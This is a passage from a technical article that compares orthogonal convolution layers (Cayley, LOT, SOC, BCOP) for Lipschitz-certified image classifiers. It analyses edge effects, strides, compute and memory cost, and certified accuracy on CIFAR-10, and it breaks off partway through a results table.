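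We can see why by following one bright pixel through a layer that preserves lengths. If the pixel is in the middle of the image, all the kernel's weights for its channel appear in the output, so their squares must sum to 1. If it is in the top left corner, the weights that move it up or left fall outside the image. The squares of the remaining weights must also sum to 1, so the weights that fell outside must be zero. In the same way, the bottom right corner rules out the weights that move a pixel down or right, so only the central weight is left. For layers that reduce the number of channels, the same argument applies to the weights that each output pixel reads.

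A network could also leave out the padding and compute outputs only where the kernel fits inside the image. For kernels larger than 1 by 1, this "valid" convolution is even more restrictive. Achour and colleagues show that it can't be orthogonal if the layer has at least as many output as input channels and the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide. Two opposite corner pixels each affect the output through only one kernel position, and that position is different for each corner. Orthogonality requires the squared weights at each of these positions to sum to 1. But a pixel in the middle of the image is multiplied by the weights at both positions, so its squared weights sum to at least 2, when they should also sum to 1.

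With wrap-around, by contrast, every pixel has the same surroundings, and orthogonal convolutions exist for almost all the layer shapes in common use. Wrap-around makes the Fourier transform convenient, but a convolution that combines neighbouring pixels and preserves the length of every input also needs it, or something else that treats the edge like the rest of the image. The two results don't rule out layers that are only approximately orthogonal.

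### The kernel changes with the size of the image

The orthogonal kernel generally covers the whole grid, because orthogonalizing the matrix at each frequency separately doesn't keep the kernel within the k by k window of the stored one. The kernel also depends on the grid size, because a larger grid has more frequencies at which the matrices have to be unitary.

In the running example, the stored kernel has a single weight of 1/2 at offset 1. The table shows the orthogonal kernel that the Cayley transform produces from it for signals of different lengths. A negative offset moves the signal to the left.

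| Offset | 4 positions | 8 positions | Very long signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| −2 | | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.583 | −0.586 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| 3 | | −0.083 | −0.101 |
| 4 | | 0.083 | 0.042 |

For eight positions, the exact weights are 5/12, −7/12, 3/12, −1/12, 1/12, 1/12, 3/12 and 7/12, starting at offset 0 and wrapping round. Their squares sum to 1, as orthogonality requires. LOT's kernels also change with the number of positions. LOT turns the stored kernel (1, 1/2) into one that starts with 0.947 and 0.224 on four positions, and with 0.935 and 0.257 on eight.

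The differences shrink as the grid grows. On a very long signal, each weight beyond offset 1 is about 0.414 times as large as the one before it, so the weights are negligible well before the other side of a 32-position grid. If the stored weight is 5 instead of 1/2, the factor is about 0.905, and the kernel still has sizeable weights halfway across. Image size therefore matters most for layers with large stored weights and for the small grids deep inside a network.

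A network that processes images of a new size has to orthogonalize its stored kernels again. The new layers are exactly orthogonal but apply different kernels. Keeping the old kernels would be worse, because the layers can lose their orthogonality. When the four-position kernel is padded with zeros and used on eight positions, the resulting convolution has singular values from 0.54 to 1.31, whereas an orthogonal one would have singular values all equal to 1.

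A kernel that is short to begin with does not have this problem. Achour and colleagues prove that if a k by k kernel gives an orthogonal circular convolution on one grid at least 2k − 1 wide, it does so on every such grid. Orthogonality depends on the products of the kernel with shifted copies of itself. On grids this wide, a shifted copy never overlaps the kernel on both sides at once, so the products don't depend on the grid's size. This result doesn't apply to the four-tap kernel above because it requires at least seven positions, and that kernel was orthogonal only on four.

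They also show that small errors in orthogonality don't grow with the size of the image. They consider a training penalty that is zero exactly when the layer is orthogonal. For a 3 by 3 layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and a stride of 2, a penalty of one millionth guarantees that the layer stretches no input by more than 1.7%, whatever the size of the image.

### Cropping the kernel

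We might hope to restore a short kernel by cutting off the weights outside the original window. On eight positions, keeping only offsets −1 to 1 leaves the weights 7/12, 5/12 and −7/12. Writing ω for the angle 2πu/8, the transform of this kernel is

5/12 + (7/6)·i·sin ω.

Its modulus is 0.417 at ω = 0 and 1.239 at ω = π/2, so the layer is neither orthogonal nor 1-Lipschitz. Ten such layers could stretch an input by a factor of up to 8.5. Dividing the kernel by 1.239 would restore the Lipschitz bound but lower the smallest singular value to 0.336, and the layer would attenuate gradients just as one-sided spectral normalization does.

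### LOT pads the image and crops the output

The *LOT* paper keeps the circular convolution but puts zeros between the edges that would otherwise touch. For a w by w image and a k by k stored kernel, each layer does the following.

1. Add k rows or columns of zeros on every side of the image, which gives a grid of width w + 2k.
2. Pad the stored kernel to the same width, orthogonalize it at every frequency of the larger grid, and apply it with wrap-around.
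3. Cut the output back to the w by w window where the image was.

For a 32 by 32 image and a 3 by 3 kernel, the larger grid is 38 by 38, so the layer orthogonalizes matrices for 1,444 frequencies instead of 1,024.

The proof that this layer is 1-Lipschitz is short. Let P be the matrix that adds the zeros and W the matrix of the orthogonal convolution on the larger grid. Cropping removes exactly the positions that P added, so its matrix is Pᵀ, and the whole layer is PᵀWP. Adding zeros does not change a signal's length, W doesn't either, and removing entries can't increase it. Hence

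‖PᵀWPx‖ ≤ ‖WPx‖ = ‖Px‖ = ‖x‖.

The layer is linear, so this also bounds the distance between the outputs for two different inputs. If W is only semi-orthogonal and reduces the number of channels, the first equals sign becomes ≤ and the conclusion still holds. The proof uses nothing specific to the polar factor, so a Cayley layer could pad and crop in the same way.

The layer no longer preserves lengths, because W can move part of the signal into the border, where the crop removes it. In the running example, k = 2 and LOT's orthogonal kernel is the right shift. The signal (8, 4, 2, 6) becomes (0, 0, 8, 4, 2, 6, 0, 0) after padding and (0, 0, 0, 8, 4, 2, 6, 0) after the shift. Cropping leaves (0, 8, 4, 2). The squared length falls from 120 to 84, and a signal whose only nonzero number is the last one would become all zeros.

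Only 1 by 1 convolutions can avoid this loss, as in Achour and colleagues' theorem. Any nonzero offset moves some pixel in the window into the border, so the layer can preserve every length only if the weights at all those offsets are zero. With padding and cropping, LOT gives up exact orthogonality to treat the edges differently, and keeps only the Lipschitz bound that the certificate needs.

How much length a layer loses depends on how far its kernel spreads and on the size of the grid. With a 3 by 3 stored kernel, the border makes up 29% of the padded grid for a 32 by 32 image and 67% for an 8 by 8 one. If a kernel spread a pixel evenly over the padded grid of the 8 by 8 image, the crop would keep only a third of the pixel's squared length. In training, the gradient passes through the transposed matrix PᵀWᵀP, so it can also lose length at the edges.

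With cropping, shifts also lose part of the image. In the paper's pseudocode, the top left weight of the stored kernel has offset zero, so a 3 by 3 kernel whose only nonzero weight is in the middle moves the image by one row and one column. Wrap-around alone keeps the row and column that move past the edge, but cropping discards them at each such layer.

### Does the padding stop the wrap-around?

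The *LOT* layer applies the orthogonalized kernel, which covers the whole padded grid and can reach across the added zeros to the opposite edge of the image. *LOT* states that the wrapped kernel overlaps only these zeros. That would be true of a k by k kernel, which extends at most k − 1 positions past the edge, where there are k zeros.

Circular convolution makes the first column of an unpadded 32 by 32 grid adjacent to the last, so the weight applied to each pixel's left neighbour also carries the last column into the first. On the padded 38 by 38 grid, six columns of zeros separate the two edges, so the weight that carries the last column into the first is the one applied elsewhere to the pixel seven columns to the left. Padding by k pixels on each side moves the opposite edge from a distance of 1 to a distance of 2k + 1.

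How much this helps depends on how quickly the weights shrink with distance. With the Cayley transform and a stored weight of 1/2, the orthogonal kernel's weight has size 0.586 at distance 1 and 0.003 at distance 7, so almost nothing crosses the gap. With a stored weight of 5, the weight at distance 7 is still about half as large as the one at distance 1. The *LOT* paper does not report how far its trained kernels spread, so we can't tell how much wrap-around remains in its networks. The certificates are valid either way, since the proof above holds for any orthogonal W.

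### The effect on certified accuracy

The *LOT* paper compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, using LipConvnet-20.

| Edges | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 61.15% | 43.83% | 28.78% |
| Padded and cropped | 63.54% | 47.15% | 32.12% |

Padding raised certified accuracy by 2.39, 3.32 and 3.34 points. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs of Trockman and Kolter's network, and larger than LOT's gains from averaging each layer's output with its input.

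LOT's lead over SOC in this network depends on padding. With circular edges, LOT trails SOC at all three radii, by 0.72 to 2.30 points. The padded result also used averaging, so LOT needed both padding and averaging for its full lead.

Trockman and Kolter expected wrap-around to matter little for images with a centred subject, since the edges then contain mostly background. Most CIFAR-10 images have a centred subject, but the ablation still shows a clear difference. This may be because the argument fits the first layers better than the later ones. In a 32 by 32 grid, 12% of the positions lie on the edge. This rises to 44% after two halvings, when the grid is 8 by 8, and to 75% after three, when it is 4 by 4. A 3 by 3 kernel at any edge position mixes opposite sides of the image, and in the later layers these positions also hold information about the subject.

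However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrap-around, because the padded network also loses part of the signal at every edge and orthogonalizes its kernels on larger grids. The combined effect is positive for LOT at this depth, even though the layers no longer preserve lengths. Trockman and Kolter's expectation concerned Cayley layers in shallower networks, where wrap-around may do less harm.

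### Strides

A convolution with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second row and column. With equal numbers of input and output channels, its output has a quarter as many values as its input, so it can't have an inverse. The Cayley transform can't be applied to its matrix W either, because W − W* is defined only when W is square.

A stride also merges frequencies. On a signal of four positions, a stride of 2 keeps only the first and third entries, so the waves (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, 1). In an image, the same stride combines four input frequencies into each output frequency, which then depends on 4c_in numbers instead of c_in.

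Achour and colleagues show that, with wrap-around, strided orthogonal convolutions exist whenever the stride is no larger than the kernel. A common exception is the residual network shortcut that doubles the channels with a 1 by 1 kernel and a stride of 2. It reads one pixel in four, so at each output position it computes 2c outputs from only c numbers. The layer can't be semi-orthogonal because these outputs can't all be independent.

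Invertible downsampling avoids both problems by moving each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four channels before an ordinary convolution. This rearrangement preserves the norm of the image. In one dimension, the signal (8, 4, 2, 6) becomes two channels, (8, 2) and (4, 6), which the convolution then mixes.

This arrangement includes every strided convolution. For example, a kernel (k₀, k₁, k₂) with a stride of 2 computes k₀x_{2r} + k₁x_{2r−1} + k₂x_{2r−2}. After downsampling, the first and third terms use neighbouring entries of the first channel and the second term uses an entry of the second channel, so the sum is an ordinary two-channel convolution with a kernel of width 2.

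The rearranged layer has more weights for the same kernel size. A 3 by 3 convolution with a stride of 2 that goes from 32 channels to 64 has 18,432 weights. Rearranging the input gives it 128 channels, so the layer then has 73,728 weights, and its kernel covers a 6 by 6 area of the original image. The *LOT* paper points out that larger strides work similarly. A stride of 3 would move each 3 by 3 block into nine channels.

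Scaled average pooling is a simpler replacement with no weights to train. Ordinary average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks gives each pixel a weight of 1/4, so each row of its matrix has length √(4/16) = 1/2. This pooling halves the length of a constant image and shrinks every other image at least as much. Multiplying the output by 2 gives each row length 1. The blocks don't overlap, so the rows are also perpendicular and the layer is semi-orthogonal. For m by m blocks, the factor is m.

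The scaled version preserves the length of a constant image but outputs zero for any pattern that averages to zero within every block. It keeps one number out of every four, and that number is always the same combination of the four. With invertible downsampling followed by a convolution, the network learns which combinations to keep, and a layer that goes from 32 to 64 channels keeps two numbers out of every four.

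## What does orthogonalizing at every frequency cost in time and memory?

Every training step changes the stored kernel, so the Cayley layer and LOT must orthogonalize all their frequency matrices again. In wide layers, this takes more computation than applying the convolution to a whole batch of images.

### Counting the operations

Consider a Cayley layer with c input and c output channels on an n by n grid. A forward pass involves four kinds of work:

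- **Transforming the kernel.** Each of the c² pairs of channels has its own padded n by n array, and the fast Fourier transform of one array takes about n² log₂(n²) operations.
- **Inverting the matrices.** About n²/2 frequencies need a c by c inverse, which takes about c³ multiplications each.
- **Transforming the images.** Every channel of every image goes through a Fourier transform, and every output channel goes through an inverse transform.
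- **Applying the matrices.** At each frequency, each image needs c² multiplications.

Each layer processes the kernel and computes the inverses once per batch, whatever the batch size. The table gives the leading terms for two layers and a batch of 128 images.

| | 64 channels, 32 by 32 grid | 512 channels, 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matrices | 544 | 40 |
| Transforming the kernel | 4.2 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
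| Inverting the matrices | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁹ |
| Transforming images and outputs | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁷ |
| Applying the matrices | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |

The wider layer has less than a tenth as many matrices, but each takes 512 times as much work to invert, so inverting them all takes about 38 times as much work.

For a batch of b images, the ratio of computation for inverting to computation for applying is c³/(bc²) = c/b, which is 1/2 for the narrower layer and 4 for the wider one. The layer orthogonalizes once per batch, so larger batches reduce the computation per image. An epoch (one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images) takes 391 steps with batches of 128 and 196 with batches of 256.

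The kernel size k doesn't appear in any of these counts, because the layer first pads every kernel to the size of the grid. Trockman and Kolter could therefore enlarge their kernels from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 without increasing these counts. In an ordinary convolution, the same change multiplies the work by 25/9, or about 2.8.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives similar totals. It estimates the computation on the Cayley layer's weights at about n²c³, which covers an inverse and a matrix product at half the frequencies. The published code multiplies (I + A)⁻¹ by I − A, but could avoid this product by using the equivalent formula 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I.

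Operation counts show how the amount of computation grows, but they predict actual running times poorly. An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid takes about 4.8 × 10⁹ multiplications for 128 images. The Cayley layer takes fewer, even counting each complex multiplication as four real ones. Yet Trockman and Kolter's residual networks took three to four times as long to train with Cayley convolutions as with ordinary ones. One likely reason is that graphics processors and their software are highly optimized for ordinary convolutions, while inverting a matrix takes many steps that must wait for earlier ones.

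The layer can invert the matrices for different frequencies in parallel. Trockman and Kolter note that with enough hardware, the running time could approach n² log n + c³, as if the layer inverted only one matrix. A real processor has a limited number of arithmetic units, so the running time still depends on the number of frequencies, n², once the matrices are large enough to keep all the units busy.

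### Where in the network the work falls

Image classifiers commonly halve the width and height of the grid and double the number of channels from one stage to the next. This leaves the work of an ordinary convolution, which is proportional to n²c², unchanged, but doubles the work of the inversions, which is proportional to n²c³. Orthogonalization therefore takes a growing share of the work in later stages.

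Invertible downsampling can make the increase much steeper, because it multiplies the channels by four. If the next layer keeps them all, n²c³ grows by a factor of 64/4 = 16. For example, a layer with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid might come before one with 128 channels on a 16 by 16 grid.

Networks usually avoid most of this increase by reducing the channels in the same layer. If the layer after downsampling reduces 128 channels to 64, the Cayley inverses are 64 by 64 and the work only doubles.

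### LOT's ten iterations

LOT replaces each inverse with ten steps of the Newton iteration. Each step takes three matrix products: it computes Z_kY_k, then multiplies 3I − Z_kY_k by Y_k and by Z_k. The ten steps therefore take about 30c³ multiplications per frequency, compared with c³ for one inverse. Graphics processors handle matrix products better than inverses, so the difference in time should be smaller.

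LOT also processes more frequencies because it adds k zeros on every side of the image. For a 3 by 3 kernel, the number of frequencies grows by a factor of (38/32)² ≈ 1.4 on a 32 by 32 grid and (14/8)² ≈ 3.1 on an 8 by 8 grid. This factor is largest in the late stages, where the matrices are also largest. Kernel size therefore affects LOT's time and memory use. With a 5 by 5 kernel, the factor on the 8 by 8 grid would be about 5.1.

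The next table compares the work in successive stages of a network with 3 by 3 kernels. The column for ordinary convolution counts the work of processing a batch of 128 images, while the other columns count only the work of orthogonalizing the weights. Both methods are assumed to skip the redundant half of the frequencies.

| Channels | Grid | Ordinary convolution | Cayley inverses | LOT iterations |
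|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 by 32 | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁹ |
| 128 | 16 by 16 | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 256 | 8 by 8 | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 512 | 4 by 4 | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |

In the last stage, LOT needs about 150 times as many multiplications as the Cayley layer. A factor of 30 comes from the iteration and a factor of five from the padding.

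The *Technical Appendix* to the 2024 comparison gives a higher count for LOT before padding, 4n²c³ per step, because it counts four matrix products per step instead of three and does not halve the number of frequencies. Over ten steps, the total is 40 times the appendix's count for the Cayley layer. The gap was much smaller in the comparison's timed runs, where the Cayley layer completed 1.6 to 6.4 times as many epochs as LOT.

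According to the count in the appendix, LOT's iterations require more computation than applying the finished matrices whenever c is larger than b/40. With batches of 256 images, this holds for any layer with at least seven channels, so larger batches reduce the computation per image in almost every layer. *LOT* identifies training time and memory as the method's major limitation but reports only evaluation times.

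### Memory during training

Training also needs memory for the intermediate results that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. An ordinary convolution stores k²c² weights. The Cayley layer keeps three matrices, the transformed kernel, the inverse and the final product, at each of about n²/2 frequencies. Prach and colleagues therefore put its memory for the weights at 1.5n²c² entries. For a 3 by 3 kernel on a 32 by 32 grid, this is about 170 times the number of entries in the kernel.

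A complex number in 32-bit precision takes eight bytes. With 64 channels, these matrices need about 50 megabytes on the 32 by 32 grid. A layer with 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid needs about 200 megabytes.

LOT needs far more memory because it has more products to differentiate. The derivative of an inverse M⁻¹ is −M⁻¹ dM M⁻¹, which uses only the inverse, but the gradient of a matrix product requires both factors. LOT must therefore store Y_k, Z_k and 3I − Z_kY_k for each of its ten steps, or about 30 matrices per frequency. On the padded grids, even with half the frequencies left out, this takes roughly 0.75 gigabytes for the 64-channel layer and 7 gigabytes for the 512-channel one. Prach and colleagues again give a higher count before padding, at 4n²c² entries per step. Over ten steps, that is about 27 times their figure for the Cayley layer.

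Using smaller batches, a common response to a memory shortage, reduces the memory needed for the images but not for the matrices, whose size doesn't depend on the batch size. SOC, by contrast, needs little memory for its weights, but it applies several convolutions in a row and has to store each result for every image. With the usual five terms in training, it needs about five times as much memory for the images as an ordinary convolution, compared with 2.5 times for the Cayley layer and 3 times for LOT.

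### Measured training times

Trockman and Kolter timed their layer against BCOP and RKO on CIFAR-10 in three networks. KWLarge has four convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. Trockman and Kolter also timed versions of KWLarge with up to eight times as many channels. The other two, ResNet9 and the wider WideResNet10-10, are residual networks. The table gives average seconds per epoch.

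| Network | Cayley | BCOP | RKO | Ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWLarge | 9.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 | |
| KWLarge, 2 times as wide | 17.5 | 53.7 | 50.2 | |
| KWLarge, 3 times as wide | 32.3 | 136.0 | 131.4 | |
| KWLarge, 6 times as wide | 133.4 | 1,050.6 | 1,035.0 | |
| KWLarge, 8 times as wide | 260.3 | | | |
| ResNet9 | 43.9 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 14.6 |
| WideResNet10-10 | 210.6 | 109.4 | 99.5 | 48.4 |

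The normal-width KWLarge ran on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti and the wider versions ran on a Quadro RTX 8000, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the next four. BCOP and RKO have no result at eight times the normal width. Trockman and Kolter report that BCOP needed too much time and memory at that width.

The Cayley network is about eight times as fast as BCOP in the KWLarge that is six times as wide, but only about half as fast as BCOP in WideResNet10-10. Trockman and Kolter suggest that the Cayley layer is slower in residual networks because the convolutions in those networks have more channels and larger grids. This fits the operation counts, since the number of operations for the inverses grows with n²c³. BCOP builds a small kernel directly, so its work on the weights doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

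The fully connected layers probably explain much of the Cayley layer's lead in KWLarge. The BCOP and RKO networks orthogonalize these layers with the Björck–Bowie algorithm, while the Cayley network uses the Cayley transform. BCOP and RKO treat convolutions quite differently, yet at six times the normal width their times differ by less than 2%. This suggests that both networks spend most of their time on shared work, most likely the Björck–Bowie steps.

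For a fully connected layer with p outputs and q inputs, or the reverse, where p is at least q, one Björck–Bowie step needs two matrix products, or about 2pq² multiplications. The rectangular Cayley formula needs about the same number for the whole transform, while the Björck–Bowie algorithm repeats its step several times and so takes several times as much work. The KWLarge times are for complete networks, so they include this difference in the fully connected layers and don't show that Cayley convolutions are eight times as fast as BCOP's.

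Cayley fully connected layers add much less time in WideResNet10-10. With ordinary convolutions, replacing the Cayley fully connected layers with unconstrained ones only reduced the time per epoch from 48.4 to 46.1 seconds. The Cayley convolutions add 162 seconds per epoch, which is almost all of the Cayley network's extra time.

Trockman and Kolter also timed single convolutional layers with batches of 128 images. The Cayley layer did best against BCOP with small grids, large kernels, and different numbers of input and output channels. BCOP tended to be faster on very large grids, or on fairly large ones with many channels. Both were much slower than ordinary convolutions in every setting.

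The counts in the *Technical Appendix* support this. They give about c³(kt + k³) for BCOP's work on its weights, where t is the number of Björck–Bowie steps, and n²c³ for the Cayley layer. With t = 3 and k = 3, BCOP's count is 36c³, so the Cayley layer needs less work on grids smaller than 6 by 6. With k = 5, the two are equal on a grid of about 12 by 12. The exact crossing points mean little, because the counts ignore constant factors and differences between the operations.

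The Cayley network's time per epoch also grows more slowly than c³. Tripling the width from two to six times normal should multiply the work of computing the inverses by 27, but the time grew only 7.6-fold. The inverses are only part of an epoch's work, and larger matrices use the processor more efficiently.

### After training, the layer can store its matrices

Orthogonalization depends on the weights but not on the images, so a trained layer can store its orthogonal matrices and reuse them. Each new image then needs only the Fourier transforms and a multiplication by the stored matrices, with no matrix inverses or Newton steps.

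SOC saves less this way because it has to repeat its convolutions for every image. According to Prach and colleagues, it uses five terms of the series in training and 12 in evaluation, which makes evaluation slower still.

*LOT* compares the evaluation times of the two layers on an Nvidia RTX A6000. The times are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Network | LOT | SOC |
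|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 1.41 seconds | 2.29 seconds |
| LipConvnet-10 | 1.56 seconds | 3.34 seconds |
| LipConvnet-20 | 1.96 seconds | 5.14 seconds |
| LipConvnet-40 | 3.60 seconds | 8.67 seconds |

The paper calls these times per image in one place and times for the full test set in another. They almost certainly cover the full set of 10,000 images, since a single small image would not take more than a second on this hardware.

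The abstract claims that LOT needs a third of SOC's evaluation time, but in this table LOT needs between 38% and 62%. The claim better fits the time added by each extra layer, which is about 0.06 seconds for LOT and 0.18 for SOC when going from five to 40 layers. Part of each network's evaluation time doesn't depend on depth, and this part is a larger share of the total in shallow networks.

Storing the matrices takes more memory than storing an ordinary kernel. On a 32 by 32 grid with 64 channels, the 544 complex matrices take up about 18 megabytes, while a 3 by 3 kernel takes up about 0.15 megabytes. Transforming the matrices back into a spatial kernel would save little, because the orthogonal kernel usually covers the whole grid. BCOP's finished kernel is k by k, so a BCOP layer uses no more memory or time during evaluation than an ordinary convolution.

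## What certified accuracy do these networks reach on CIFAR-10?

At a radius of 36/255, the best Cayley network of 2021 reached 61.13% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, and the best LOT network of 2022 reached 64.49%. Later networks have passed 78%. The Cayley and LOT networks differ in size, training loss and activation, so we can't tell from these two figures alone which layer is better.

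### Cayley networks in 2021

Trockman and Kolter compared convolutional layers in the KWLarge network. They trained with a target radius of 0.5, so the hinge loss was

max(0, 0.7071 − margin),

where the margin is negative for a misclassified image. An image with a margin of 0.30 adds 0.407 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.80 adds nothing. Training therefore concentrates on images that fall short of the target.

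Cross-entropy suits these networks less well because their margins are small. If the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.7, cross-entropy assigns it a probability of only 18%, and the gradient is almost as large as for a misclassified image. Brau and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by subtracting a fixed margin from the correct logit and dividing all the logits by a small temperature. A temperature of 0.1 alone would increase the lead from 0.7 to 7 and raise the probability to 99%.

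The networks used MaxMin activations, which Trockman and Kolter found more effective than ReLU. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33% | 59.16% | 65.13% |
| BCOP | 75.11% | 58.29% | 64.62% |
| RKO | 74.47% | 57.50% | 66.10% |
| Cayley, Lipschitz bound of 0.85 | 74.35% | 59.99% | 65.00% |

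The Cayley layer beats BCOP in certified accuracy by 0.87 points, about 2.4 times the standard deviation between Cayley runs, so the lead is small but probably real. The difference in clean accuracy is well within the variation between runs. OSSN, which only divides by the largest singular value, is further behind, with 71.69% clean and 55.71% certified accuracy.

The two networks also orthogonalized their fully connected layers differently, but that difference doesn't explain the lead. When Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley transform both inside BCOP and in the fully connected layers, certified accuracy fell slightly, to 57.94%.

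The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that search for harmful perturbations of up to the same size. The share of images that a network classifies correctly under every such perturbation lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. This range is 59.16% to 65.13% for the Cayley network and 57.50% to 66.10% for RKO, so RKO could be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. Trockman and Kolter estimated the slope of each network's output near the images at about 0.74 for Cayley and 0.67 for RKO. The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both, so it probably underestimates RKO's robustness more.

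### What does a Lipschitz bound of 0.85 change?

Trockman and Kolter multiplied each of the network's m layers by L^(1/m) to lower its overall bound to L. They chose L = 0.85 because it brought the Cayley network's clean accuracy close to RKO's. The Cayley network's certified accuracy then rose to 59.99%, about 2.5 points above RKO's.

It may seem surprising that this helps, because scaling the logits changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The explanation is probably the loss. If G is a 1-Lipschitz network, then 0.85·G has a bound of 0.85, and its hinge loss is

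max(0, 0.7071 − 0.85·margin of G) = 0.85 · max(0, 0.832 − margin of G).

Apart from the constant factor, this is the loss of an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network with a target margin of 0.832, which corresponds to a target radius of 0.588 instead of 0.5. Training with it gives larger margins but somewhat lower clean accuracy.

The derivation assumes that the target stays at 0.7071. The paper's formula for the target, √2·L·0.5, includes L, but the measured change in accuracy suggests that the target stayed fixed, because a target that shrank with L would cancel almost all of the effect. Trockman and Kolter also found that varying the target radius itself trades clean accuracy against robustness.

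### Wider networks, normalized inputs and ResNets

Tripling KWLarge's width and enlarging its kernels to 5 by 5 gave the best Cayley result, 61.13%. Trockman and Kolter report 60.55% for BCOP in the same configuration. However, their table of results by width also lists 61.13% for the Cayley layer at triple width, without mentioning a larger kernel, and 59.69% for BCOP. It is therefore unclear how much the larger kernel contributed and whether the lead over BCOP is 0.58 or 1.44 points.

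Further widening did not help. The Cayley network's certified accuracy was 60.37% at six times the normal width and 61.03% at eight times. All the networks in the table trained for 100 epochs, and Trockman and Kolter note that the wider ones may need more.

These networks got their best certified results when they took pixel values between 0 and 1 directly. Image classifiers usually normalize their inputs by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, this division multiplies differences between images by up to about 4.1, so an image needs a margin of about 0.82 instead of 0.20 to be certified at a radius of 36/255. With normalized inputs, KWLarge's clean accuracy rose to 79.87%, but its certified accuracy fell to 38.67%.

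Residual networks didn't improve certified accuracy either. With normalized inputs and Cayley layers, ResNet9 reached 81.70% clean accuracy and 71.17% under AutoAttack, but withstanding an attack doesn't prove that a prediction is robust. Trockman and Kolter don't explain why certified accuracy didn't improve. One possible reason is that these networks lose more of the signal than KWLarge does, because their residual connections average a layer's input and output, and they shrink the grid by pooling instead of invertible downsampling.

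*LOT* reports a similar failure with a ResNet-18 that used averages instead of residual sums and batch normalization without rescaling by the variance. With LOT layers, this network reached 68.85% clean accuracy and 45.46% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The much shallower LipConvnet-5 reached 77.20% and 61.76% with the same loss and activation.

### LOT networks in 2022

The main experiments in *LOT* use LipConvnet networks with 5 to 40 convolutional layers, along with two techniques that Singla, Singla and Feizi developed for SOC networks.

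The first is certificate regularization, which adds the term

−γ · max(0, margin)/√2

to the loss, with γ = 0.5. For a 1-Lipschitz network, margin/√2 is the certified radius of a correctly classified image, so the term rewards large radii. An image with a margin of 0.30 has a radius of 0.212 and lowers the loss by 0.106. Misclassified images contribute nothing to this term, and the main loss has to correct them. Unlike the hinge loss, the regularizer keeps rewarding larger margins without a target at which it stops.

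The second technique is the Householder activation, which generalizes MaxMin. MaxMin leaves a pair of channel values (a, b) alone if a is at least b and otherwise swaps them, which reflects the point (a, b) across the line a = b. The Householder activation also reflects the points on one side of a line through the origin, but the network learns the line's angle. A reflection preserves length, and points on the line don't move, so the function is continuous and 1-Lipschitz.

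*LOT* reports results only with both techniques or with neither, so we can't separate their effects. In LipConvnet-20 with LOT layers, adding both lowered clean accuracy from 77.86% to 77.12% but raised certified accuracy from 63.54% to 64.30% at 36/255 and from 32.12% to 36.34% at 108/255. The gain is larger at the larger radius, which fits the regularizer's purpose.

The certificates also depend on a correct implementation of the activation. If these networks used the version that lacked a factor of 1/√2, which Boissin and colleagues later corrected, their certified accuracies are too high. The 63.54% result is unaffected because that network used neither technique.

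The next table compares LOT and SOC with both techniques. Certified accuracy is at 36/255.

| Convolutional layers | SOC, clean | LOT, clean | SOC, certified | LOT, certified | LOT's lead in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.31% | 76.34% | 60.37% | 62.07% | 1.70 |
| 10 | 76.23% | 76.50% | 62.57% | 63.12% | 0.55 |
| 15 | 76.39% | 76.86% | 62.96% | 63.84% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 76.34% | 77.12% | 62.63% | 64.30% | 1.67 |
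| 25 | 75.21% | 76.83% | 61.98% | 64.49% | 2.51 |
| 30 | 74.23% | 77.12% | 60.64% | 64.36% | 3.72 |
| 35 | 74.25% | 76.91% | 61.30% | 63.55% | 2.25 |
| 40 | 72.59% | 76.75% | 59.04% | 63.50% | 4.46 |

The abstract highlights the last row, an improvement from 59.04% with SOC to 63.50% with LOT. But at that depth of 40 layers, SOC is 3.92 points below its best result, which it reaches with 15 layers, while LOT is only 0.99 points below its own best. If we compare the best network for each layer type, LOT leads by 1.53 points (64.49% to 62.96%), and by 1.29 points at 72/255 and 1.28 points at 108/255.

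LOT's lead is consistent across depths, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The lead also includes the effect of averaging, which only LOT used here.

### Adding 500,000 unlabelled images

*LOT* also tests semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled images. One network trains on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images, then labels 500,000 unlabelled images. A second network trains on all 550,000. These are the results for LipConvnet-20 with both techniques.

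| Layer | Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | labelled only | 76.34% | 62.63% | 48.69% | 36.04% |
| SOC | with unlabelled | 70.95% | 61.72% | 51.78% | 42.01% |
| LOT | labelled only | 77.12% | 64.30% | 49.49% | 36.34% |
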